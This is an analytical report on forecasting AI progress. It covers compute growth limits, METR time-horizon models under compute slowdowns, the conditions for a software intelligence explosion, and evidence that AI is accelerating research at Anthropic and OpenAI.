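Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of the same foundation, defended Cotra's report in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but valued the method as a way to limit the plausible dates. On this view, a range of 13 orders of magnitude is still informative, because anyone who thought transformative AI was centuries away would have to explain why even evolution's total computation would not be enough, or why effective compute would stop growing long before it reached the lower estimates.

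The range worked less well as a limit on how soon AI might arrive. Cotra's model gave AI less than a 10% chance of arriving by the dates many forecasters now consider most likely. She used a probability distribution for the compute requirement but single values for the price trend and algorithmic progress, a weakness that Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organization Apollo Research identified in 2022. The blogger nostalgebraist had also warned that the elaborate model depended on a few rough guesses, including one about algorithmic progress. A range of growth rates would have given more probability to both early and late dates.

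## Capability forecasts if compute growth slows

Compute-threshold forecasts depend heavily on how fast compute grows, and that growth will probably slow because each increase requires more money, electricity and chips than the last, and takes longer to complete. Forecasters therefore need to estimate how much more slowly AI capabilities would improve as a result. The most explicit attempt uses METR's time horizon, but measurements from 2026 cast doubt on several of the attempt's assumptions.

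### Why compute growth may slow

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued in detail for a slowdown in compute growth. They first argue that a thousandfold increase in compute would cost at least a thousand times as much, and that investors cannot know beforehand whether it will be profitable. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. Investors are more likely to fund a tenfold increase, wait until the resulting models are on sale, and then decide whether to fund another.

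Larger increases also take longer to build:

| Investment in compute | Main constraint | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting GPUs | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying GPUs | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data center | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
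| $300 billion | Building a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

A developer needs only days to rent enough GPUs for a training run of about 10^24 FLOP. Buying hundreds of thousands of GPUs usually means building a data center for them, and a still larger purchase may need its own power plant. Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. Existing chip factories would not be enough for a $300 billion purchase, which might involve tens or hundreds of millions of GPUs, while TSMC produced one to two million H100s in 2024.

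Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait for new compute. In 2025 OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and its dollar value was growing about 2.2× a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, or about 2035 after allowing for longer waits. An increase of less than a hundredfold adds less than two years to any single wait, but the total delay is longer because the waits accumulate from one step to the next.

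The one-year figure is a best guess. Elsewhere the same essay puts it at eight months, with four months plausible. Developers can also build faster than usual, as xAI did when it finished its Colossus data center, with over 100,000 GPUs, in 122 days. A government that badly wanted more compute could pay to shorten the wait further, and investors might not wait for sales figures if they could estimate a model's value from better benchmarks.

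The argument is about a developer's total compute. Edelman and Ho thought leading companies could keep increasing the compute for their largest training runs by 5× a year for another year or two by taking compute from other uses.

### Chip supply and spending in 2026

The supply of AI chips is already growing more slowly than in 2023. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter had grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it had grown roughly sixfold. Some evidence suggests that growth has kept slowing since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in one quarter of 2026 as in the quarter before.

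Money has not run short so far. Capital spending by Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft was $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier (Williams, 2026, *19 charts that explain the state of AI*). Politics may become a constraint, since many candidates in the November 2026 US elections campaigned against data centers.

A leading developer's computing power can grow faster than the world's chip supply for a while if the developer takes a larger share of that supply. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4× a year in 2024 and 2025. If the world's total AI compute grew 2.5× a year, a developer growing at 4× would multiply its share by 1.6 each year. Starting from a tenth of the total, it would have all of it in about five years, so its growth would have to slow towards the world's rate well before then.

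### A model of slower progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a slowdown would do to the time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time. Their first equation is

Y = F(A·C)

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms, so A·C is effective compute. F is a smooth function that converts effective compute into a horizon. Let γ be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Then

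growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Growth here means the yearly change in a quantity's logarithm. On this scale, 4× a year is twice as fast as 2× a year, because the quantity doubles every six months instead of every year.

The second equation describes research on algorithms:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

E is experimental compute. The constant λ measures how much faster research goes with more of it, and β measures how much harder new ideas are to find as algorithms improve. The equation comes from the economist Charles Jones, who used it in 1995 to explain economic growth. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithms:

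growth of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

If experimental compute grows steadily, this ratio settles at a fixed value. When algorithms improve too quickly, A^β outgrows E^λ and progress slows down. When they improve too slowly, the ratio rises and progress speeds up. The two balance when

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that half of any imbalance disappears within months if compute keeps growing as fast as it has recently. The adjustment takes somewhat longer once compute growth slows.

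They then assume that training and experimental compute stay fixed shares of everything a developer spends on research and development (R&D). Both therefore grow as fast as the total, and the equations combine into

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

Compute and the time horizon both grew at fairly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been fairly constant too. F must therefore be a power law, with Y proportional to (A·C)^γ. If the power law continues to hold, the horizon's growth rate will stay proportional to compute's.

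For example, suppose the time horizon has been doubling every 7 months. If compute growth halves, the horizon will double every 14 months. Going from 5-hour tasks to 160-hour tasks, roughly a month of full-time work, requires five doublings, which would take almost six years instead of three.

In OpenAI's record, R&D compute and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate. If they continue to do so, the horizon will grow by about the same factor as compute each year:

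| Yearly growth of R&D compute | Doubling time of the horizon | Time from 5-hour to 160-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3× (past rate) | 7 months | 2.9 years |
| 2.5× | 9 months | 3.8 years |
| 1.8× (half the past rate) | 14 months | 5.8 years |
| 1.5× | about 21 months | 8.5 years |

The second row shows what would happen if a developer's compute grew only as fast as new chip capacity does now. The table does not extend to zero growth, because the proportional rule would then give a horizon that never rises, while the research equation allows algorithms to keep improving on fixed compute, though ever more slowly.

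### Testing the power law on Llama and Qwen

The model implies that, with algorithms held fixed, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in size and training compute. They ran METR's own tasks only on the Llama models, and less carefully than METR normally does. For most of the 30 data points, they inferred the time horizon from scores on other benchmarks.

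Whitfill and colleagues fitted one slope to both families and all the benchmarks, with a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark. This explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (an R² of 0.906). The trend flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained its models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on the same text, which gave the largest less text per parameter. To adjust for this, they used the Chinchilla formula to calculate the minimum compute needed to reach the same loss with the best balance of model size and data, which raised the R² to 0.949.

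The adjusted slope was about 0.454, so ten times the training compute with the same algorithms would make the horizon about 2.8 times as long. The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it supports only part of the model, because any theory with a constant γ would pass the same test regardless of its assumptions about research. The sample is also small, at two families, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the result decisive.

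The slope also implies algorithmic progress of about 3.5× a year (95% confidence interval about 1.9× to 37×), because growth in the horizon that compute cannot explain must come from better algorithms. The central estimate is close to the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues and, unlike theirs, includes post-training, but the interval is too wide to settle the dispute over the rate.

### Delays of four and seven years

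Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projection of its compute spending until 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute would grow at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

If the old trend in the time horizon continued, AI agents would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks by 2029. With the slowdown, they would reach it in 2033. They would reach an 80% success rate seven years later than on the old trend.

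The delay is longer for 80% reliability because that milestone is further away. Milestones that AI agents reach before 2028 are not delayed. After that, if growth has halved, each remaining year of progress takes two years. A slowdown therefore delays AI agents' ability to do year-long tasks more than their ability to do month-long ones.

A constant γ may be too optimistic. Even after the adjustment, the Llama and Qwen data flatten slightly at the top. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ decline as compute grew, the R² rose to 0.972, and the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability increased from two years to seven. With diminishing returns, agents need more compute to reach each milestone, so more of that compute has to be added after growth slows. If returns to compute increased instead, the delays would be shorter than in the main forecast.

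The dates are best read as an illustration, as the paper recommends. They depend on one company's spending plans in 2025. The proportional rule is more useful because forecasters can apply it to any path for compute.

### People, agents and experiments

The research equation includes compute but not human labor. Whitfill and colleagues tested whether this mattered by adding labor with a weight of about two thirds and giving experimental compute the other third. OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6× a year. If that growth continued while compute growth halved, the horizon's growth would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. If staff growth slowed as much as compute growth, the original 50% result would hold.

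AI agents now do research as well, and their number can grow much faster than a company's staff. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every human workday, up from less than one before June, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). An hour of agent time is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's time, but growth this fast gives reason to question a model that treats labor as irrelevant.

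Leaving AI labor out of the equation also rules out a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. If only compute limits research, adding AI researchers does not speed it up. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their forecast holds only until such an explosion begins. Including AI labor could change the forecast completely.

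METR thinks AI systems probably caused most of Anthropic's recent twofold speedup, which is some evidence that AI labor already matters. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the estimated range for the speedup as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. If a twofold speedup lasted, halving compute growth would only bring progress back to its earlier rate.

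Outsiders cannot check this evidence properly. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the information METR had found most useful. Much of that information was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure about those interpretations.

Compute remains scarce even for companies with many agents. OpenAI calls it a "gating factor" that may become more important as other obstacles disappear. In August the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the GPU capacity used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved about 85% of the freed capacity to other models, which suggests that they had plenty of other experiments waiting for chips.

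The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI's available compute had grown significantly too, so the record does not show that agents speed up research without more compute.

Developers can also partly offset a slowdown by reallocating their compute. In the version of their model that required a figure, Whitfill and colleagues put training at about a tenth of R&D compute. Moving all the rest to training would make the largest run ten times bigger and, with γ at 0.454, the horizon 2.8 times as long. But the developer could do this only once, and would have to give up its experiments.

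### Faster growth than the model assumed

Time horizons have grown faster since the period the model describes. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, puts recent growth at about 10× a year, up from about 3× before 2024. Growth of 10× a year means doubling every 3.6 months, which is close to the four-month figure in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

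After 2023, growth in new chip capacity slowed from roughly 6× to 2.5× a year, while the time horizon grew faster. This is only weak evidence against the proportional model, because leading developers' R&D compute did not follow the world's chip supply. But it does show that forecasters cannot use chip figures directly in the model's formula.

One possible explanation, from the forum post, is that developers had spent very little on reinforcement learning, so they could increase its compute much faster than their total compute. The post predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending. If this explanation is right, the fast growth is temporary and came from a change in how developers divided their compute, whereas the model assumes that division stays fixed.

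AI capabilities showed no clear sign of a slowdown by November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index that month, five points above the previous best. Epoch AI notes that the score was above even the faster trend that began with reasoning models, though it is only one data point.

The forecast delays depend heavily on how fast time horizons have been doubling recently. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026. Reaching 167 hours, or about a month of work, takes another 3.8 doublings. At one doubling every four months, AI agents would reach that horizon around mid-2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown starts, and the four-year delay would disappear. At one every seven months, they would reach it in 2028, at about the time the slowdown begins.

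### Why long tasks are hard to measure

The estimate for Opus 4.6 is extremely uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The two ends are 3.6 doublings apart, or about two years of progress at the old rate.

Cotra, who works at METR, names several causes. The benchmark contains few very long tasks, and METR estimated how long many of those would take a person instead of timing someone. The best models also complete nearly all the tasks, so the results can hardly distinguish a very good model from an even better one. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the tasks used to calculate the original time horizons took people 8 hours or less.

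Cotra nevertheless thought the result was meaningful. In January she had predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had made up much of the difference between that and her forecast, and she concluded that the forecast was much too low.

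METR had tried to improve the measurement in January by adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. METR (2026) recalculated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models, and most of the new estimates fell within the earlier confidence intervals. This supports the estimates for older models, but those for the newest models remain imprecise.

A further problem is that task difficulty does not rise evenly with task length. Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the 26 AI systems he analyzed. Part of the growth in early time horizons may have occurred because a small gain in ability was enough to cross this range. If so, the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth is too high for forecasting longer tasks.

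METR's November update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that the models did worse on tasks that required judgment than on coding. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

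Reinforcement learning helps explain the difference. It works well when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is poorly defined or takes months to appear. A month-long horizon on checkable tasks would therefore not mean that AI systems could do every kind of month-long research project. The forecast dates for month-long tasks apply mainly to software work of the kind METR originally tested.

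### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Naam (2026) argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is enormous. He compared time horizons inferred from ECI scores with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own employees' use of AI. At 80% reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The scenario *AI 2027* implied ratios of over 110.

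Those ratios compare the same models. Naam also estimated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on September 1, which he calculated was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. That implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

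OpenAI's figures support the short horizon. It reported in September that agents' success rates had risen for tasks of several lengths, but that over half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention. On November 18 it published a follow-up with success rates for agents working without help, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

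The last two columns below roughly convert these rates into horizons. The conversion places each group of tasks at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale and assumes that the log odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of task length.

| Month in 2026 | Success on 2–4 hour tasks | Success on 4–8 hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
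| October | 46% | 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, so he seems to be right about the level. His argument about growth is weaker. On this calculation, the 80% horizon rose by only about 30% in seven months, but the 50% horizon more than doubled. It doubled at a rate of once every five months, which is faster than METR's long-run trend and only a little slower than its recent one. The 50% figures are more reliable, because 2.2 hours is within the range OpenAI measured and 16 minutes is far outside it.

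Horizons should be shorter inside companies than on benchmarks. Benchmark tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, while a researcher's request may leave out context that a colleague would know, and some requests may be impossible. OpenAI's September report also used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would take a person and whether the agent had succeeded, and it left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. Naam's benchmark horizons are converted from ECI scores, not measured directly on long tasks.

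Success also varies widely by type of work. In OpenAI's November figures, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users, according to EconoTimes. A single horizon for a whole company averages over these differences and depends on which tasks employees choose to delegate.

The gap between benchmarks and real work matters more if compute growth slows. A 33-fold difference in time horizons is about five doublings. If horizons double every seven months, agents will take about three years to do in real work what they now do on benchmarks. If slower compute growth stretches the doubling time to 14 months, they will take about six years.

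## Algorithmic progress if compute stops growing

If compute stops growing, further progress has to come from better algorithms and data. In the compute-only research equation, algorithms then improve more and more slowly. AI systems that do research could change this, because better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, which can find further improvements. Progress might then speed up without new chips. Whether this would lead to a software intelligence explosion depends on a few quantities that researchers have barely begun to measure.

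### The condition for acceleration

With research labor included, the research equation becomes

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·(E^(1−α)·L^α)^λ

As before, A is the efficiency of the algorithms, E is experimental compute, and β measures how much harder ideas get to find as algorithms improve. L is research labor by people or AI systems. The constant α is labor's share of research effort, and λ measures how much faster research goes when effort increases. λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work.

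Suppose AI systems can do everything human researchers do, and that better algorithms make models cheaper to run as fast as they make them cheaper to train. A fixed number of chips can then run a number of AI researchers proportional to A. Replacing L with A and treating E as a constant gives

growth of A ∝ A^(αλ−β)

A 1% improvement in algorithms adds 1% to research labor, which speeds up research by αλ percent, but it also makes further ideas β percent harder to find. Progress therefore accelerates only if αλ is greater than β.

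The table shows one case on each side of this threshold. Both assume that α is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, so αλ is 0.3, and that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

| | Ideas get harder quickly (β = 0.6) | Ideas get harder slowly (β = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| αλ − β | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 23% longer | 7% shorter |
| Fifth doubling | 14 months | 4.5 months |
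| Time to a 32-fold gain | 4.0 years | 2.2 years |
| Time to a 1,024-fold gain | 15 years | 3.7 years |

At a constant pace, the 1,024-fold gain would take five years. In the first case there is no explosion, but AI labor still speeds up progress a great deal. With a fixed number of researchers, the same gain would take 61 years. In the second case the equation gives infinite efficiency after about seven and a half years, which is impossible, so progress would have to slow before then.

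Forecasters often combine λ and β into a single number, r = λ/β, which they estimate by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research inputs. Progress then accelerates if αr exceeds 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an estimate below this threshold. It uses annual growth of about 3.7× in research compute, 2.3× in labor and 3× in algorithmic efficiency, and gives compute two thirds of the weight. With these figures, r is about 0.96. Labor's share, α, is one third, so αr is only about 0.32.

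That result depends on two disputed inputs. If algorithms improved 10× a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess, and labor and compute mattered equally, αr would be about 1.07, just above the threshold. The post proposes experiments to narrow the range, such as randomly assigning compute budgets to research teams and measuring how much of the efficiency gain comes from data.

### Whether labor can replace experiments

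The equation above assumes that labor can always make up for a shortage of compute to some extent, so that 100 times the labor multiplies research effort by the same factor however few experiments each researcher can run. Economists describe how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a more general formula for research effort:

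F = (γ·E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute. As σ approaches 1, the formula reduces to the simpler one above. The next table shows how much research effort rises as labor increases, with compute fixed and the two weighted equally.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10× the labor | 100× the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 1.8× | 1.98× | 2× |
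| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | no limit |
| 2 (good substitutes) | 4.3× | 30× | no limit |

If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and an explosion has to end once AI labor brings effort close to it. The only exception is when β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Then a fixed staff of human researchers would eventually produce an explosion too, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, research effort eventually depends almost entirely on labor, and the condition for acceleration relaxes to λ > β.

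The ceiling on research effort can still be high if the elasticity, σ, is only slightly below 1. With σ at 0.9 and equal weights, unlimited labor would raise research effort 512-fold, enough for a great deal of progress before compute became the limit.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more compute per employee, compute and researchers are good substitutes. The estimate was 2.58, based on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

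A second specification assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. It divides research compute by the compute of a training run, because each experiment needs more compute as models grow. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments, which is the opposite of what the first specification implies.

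We cannot tell from the data which estimate is right. Companies do not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. As a result, the number of large experiments never changes in their data, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The second version fits the data more closely, with an R² of 0.98 compared with 0.86, but a close fit is to be expected because training compute appears on both sides of that regression.

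Epoch AI, quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, knew of no good estimate either. It noted that inputs in other parts of the economy are often hard to substitute for one another, and thought this should influence expectations about AI research. That is a reasonable starting point, but weak evidence about AI systems doing research, which can run as thousands of copies and might learn to get more out of small experiments.

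### What the AI Futures Project assumes

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, bases its figures for how research effort responds to each input on informed estimates from interviews and surveys rather than measurements. It assumes that 10 times the experimental compute would multiply research effort by about 2.5, and that 100 times the coding labor would only double it. In the equation, these correspond to exponents of about 0.40 on compute and 0.15 on coding labor. The project's model also limits the increase in research effort from coding labor to 15-fold.

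On these assumptions, AI systems that only write code could hardly set off an intelligence explosion. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives more weight to research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so it helps even when compute is fixed. In this model, progress can accelerate through taste alone if taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

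The project also modeled what would happen if both training and experimental compute stopped growing. With the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its more bullish forecasters, AI systems in the model's default scenario fully automated coding in 2030 and reached superintelligence 1.33 years later. When compute stopped growing at the start of 2027, they didn't fully automate coding until 2039, so progress from 2027 to that point took about four times as long. When compute stopped growing at the start of 2029, full automation of coding came only about a year later than in the default scenario, but superintelligence then took another four years.

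A compute freeze has less effect on a milestone that is already close, because developers keep the compute they have and past research continues to produce gains for a while. The 2027 result is probably too pessimistic about progress under a freeze if AI systems are already closer to automating research than they are under those settings.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on how much AI already speeds up research comes from METR's work at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's interviews with staff, about 15 in all, and its review of internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens.

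METR concluded that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had probably doubled in speed. The main measurement it could publish uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One explanation is that the figures for Anthropic's earlier progress are too low, which would exaggerate the change. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

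METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other factors had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025.

Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80% figure. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether its findings depended on what was missing. Anthropic told METR that it meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which bears most directly on whether αλ exceeds β.

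Some details make the conclusion more credible. METR had free access to the evidence, and Mowshowitz notes that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low, but says those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

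Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the speed of overall progress requires a much larger speedup in research labor. If training compute and better algorithms used to contribute equally to progress and compute still grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the speed of overall progress. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds of progress, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

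Research on algorithms also depends on experimental compute. If labor and experimental compute matter equally, labor must grow by the square of the speedup in algorithmic progress. Cotra allows for progress 2 to 3 times as fast, which would require 4 to 9 times as much labor. Ideas also get harder to find as progress speeds up, so she raises her guess to about 10 times as much. Anthropic's staff informally estimated that internal models made them about 12 times as productive.

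The agreement between these two figures is encouraging but not strong evidence. Cotra's calculation starts from METR's estimate, and people may misjudge how much AI helps them. The calculation also depends on labor's share. By the AI Futures Project's figures, tripling research effort through coding alone would take about 1,500 times as much coding labor, but Cotra's tenfold speedup applies to everything researchers do, including deciding what to test.

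If algorithms used to contribute half of Anthropic's progress and now improve three times as fast, the same arithmetic suggests that progress would initially run at 1.5 times the historical rate even if training compute stopped growing. That rate might not last long, because experimental compute would also stop growing and some of the new algorithms may need larger training runs to help much.

### A delayed gain from reinforcement learning

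In nostalgebraist's view, the acceleration at Anthropic may have little to do with AI doing research. Anthropic could have gotten the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI got a year earlier, in 2024. Each company sped up once, by about the same amount, and the rate of improvement of the best models overall did not double twice. Nobody credited AI coding agents for OpenAI's speedup, because the agents in 2024 were too weak.

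This explanation does not require secret data, since the break at Anthropic is visible in the public ECI scores. It is also consistent with METR's view that factors other than AI labor helped start the acceleration. The two accounts differ mainly over why progress is still fast. METR thinks AI labor has become the main cause, for reasons it cannot publish.

A change in model size could also explain some or all of the apparent acceleration. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone could reflect a single jump when the company introduced its larger Mythos models, with the same rate of progress before and after. He thinks the internal models METR added rule this out, since they raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9. But dprkay (2026) replotted the data in a LessWrong thread, *dprkay's Shortform*, and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth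 1.63 times as fast as before also fits quite well. In that case, the larger model size would explain only part of the apparent acceleration.

The explanations lead to different forecasts. A gain from reinforcement learning or a larger model raises the level or slope of progress once. If AI labor is the main cause and αλ exceeds β, progress should keep getting faster as models improve. One year of data from a handful of models is too little to distinguish a steeper straight line from the start of an accelerating curve. More scores in 2027 will help, especially if Anthropic also publishes each model's training compute.

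The explanation also matters if compute stops growing. AI labor could continue to speed up research on existing chips, but developers would need more compute to repeat a gain that came from training a larger model. They could still scale up reinforcement learning by moving compute from pretraining, but only until they had moved all they could spare.

### Scale-dependent improvements without more scale

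The estimates of r come from years when compute grew quickly. If much of the measured progress came from scale-dependent improvements, r would be lower once compute stopped growing. Experiments with LSTMs and Transformers show that such improvements exist, but not how much lower r would be.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses results from Gundlach and colleagues to estimate roughly how much algorithmic progress would slow if compute stopped growing. With historical growth in compute, algorithms became about 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025, doubling every 7 months. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, they would have become only 155 times as efficient, doubling every 13 months. Almost all of that smaller gain came from switching from LSTMs to Transformers, without which the doubling time would be far longer.

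The correction may even be too small, because it uses a fixed twofold gain for mixture-of-experts models. Forethought cites two other studies, with estimated gains of 7× at 10^22 FLOP and 20× at 10^20 FLOP. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grows with compute.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that scale dependence weakens the case for an explosion, but thinks the effect is small because AI companies probably measure progress over short periods. In his hypothetical example, a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the new model with the old algorithms would take 10^26 FLOP, so the company records an efficiency gain of about 3.3×.

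This figure is too high for a compute freeze, because the new algorithms benefited from the larger training run. The company should instead train the 2026 algorithms with the 2025 budget of 10^25 FLOP. If the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the resulting model, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5×. On a logarithmic scale, this correction lowers the rate of progress, and therefore r, by about 24%. The correction is smaller if the company measures progress every few months, because training compute changes less between measurements.

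Davidson is right that the size of the correction depends on how long compute grows between an algorithm's discovery and its measurement. But his argument is about companies' internal estimates, and he is guessing how companies make them. It does not hold for estimates based on many years of public models, because compute grew by factors of thousands or more over those years. Even a 24% correction could matter close to the threshold, since it would reduce an αr of 1.2 to about 0.91.

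Scale dependence could also affect which discoveries researchers make. Forethought suggests thinking of algorithmic improvements as separate pools, each of which opens when training runs become large enough for its improvements to be useful. While compute grows, new pools keep opening. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have only the pools already open, and the easiest improvements would run out. Davidson's correction adjusts the value of the algorithms researchers found, but it doesn't account for how many they would have found without growing compute.

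Forethought points out that this argument can also favor an explosion. If different algorithms are available at each scale, past progress at small scale is a poor guide to what researchers could find with today's budgets. A freeze at 10^32 FLOP might leave far more to discover than a freeze at 10^27. Nobody knows how much is left to discover at today's budgets, or how strongly reinforcement learning depends on scale. Scale dependence therefore makes progress under a freeze harder to forecast, as well as probably slower. Davidson asks AI companies to publish results for new algorithms at old compute budgets, which would help reduce the uncertainty.

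### How much compute past innovations needed

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Where the original papers gave enough detail, he estimated how much compute the inventors had used. He recorded both the total number of operations and the speed of the hardware, because some innovations need many chips for only a short time.

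The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a machine with eight GPUs. Developing ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, took negligible FLOP but needed hardware hundreds of times as fast as that machine. Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible FLOP to develop, often because they performed the same calculation more efficiently, so their inventors could test them without training a whole model.

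Barnett then estimated that about half of the innovations would have been possible if nobody could use more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. About half would also have been possible if nobody had hardware faster than eight H100 GPUs. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

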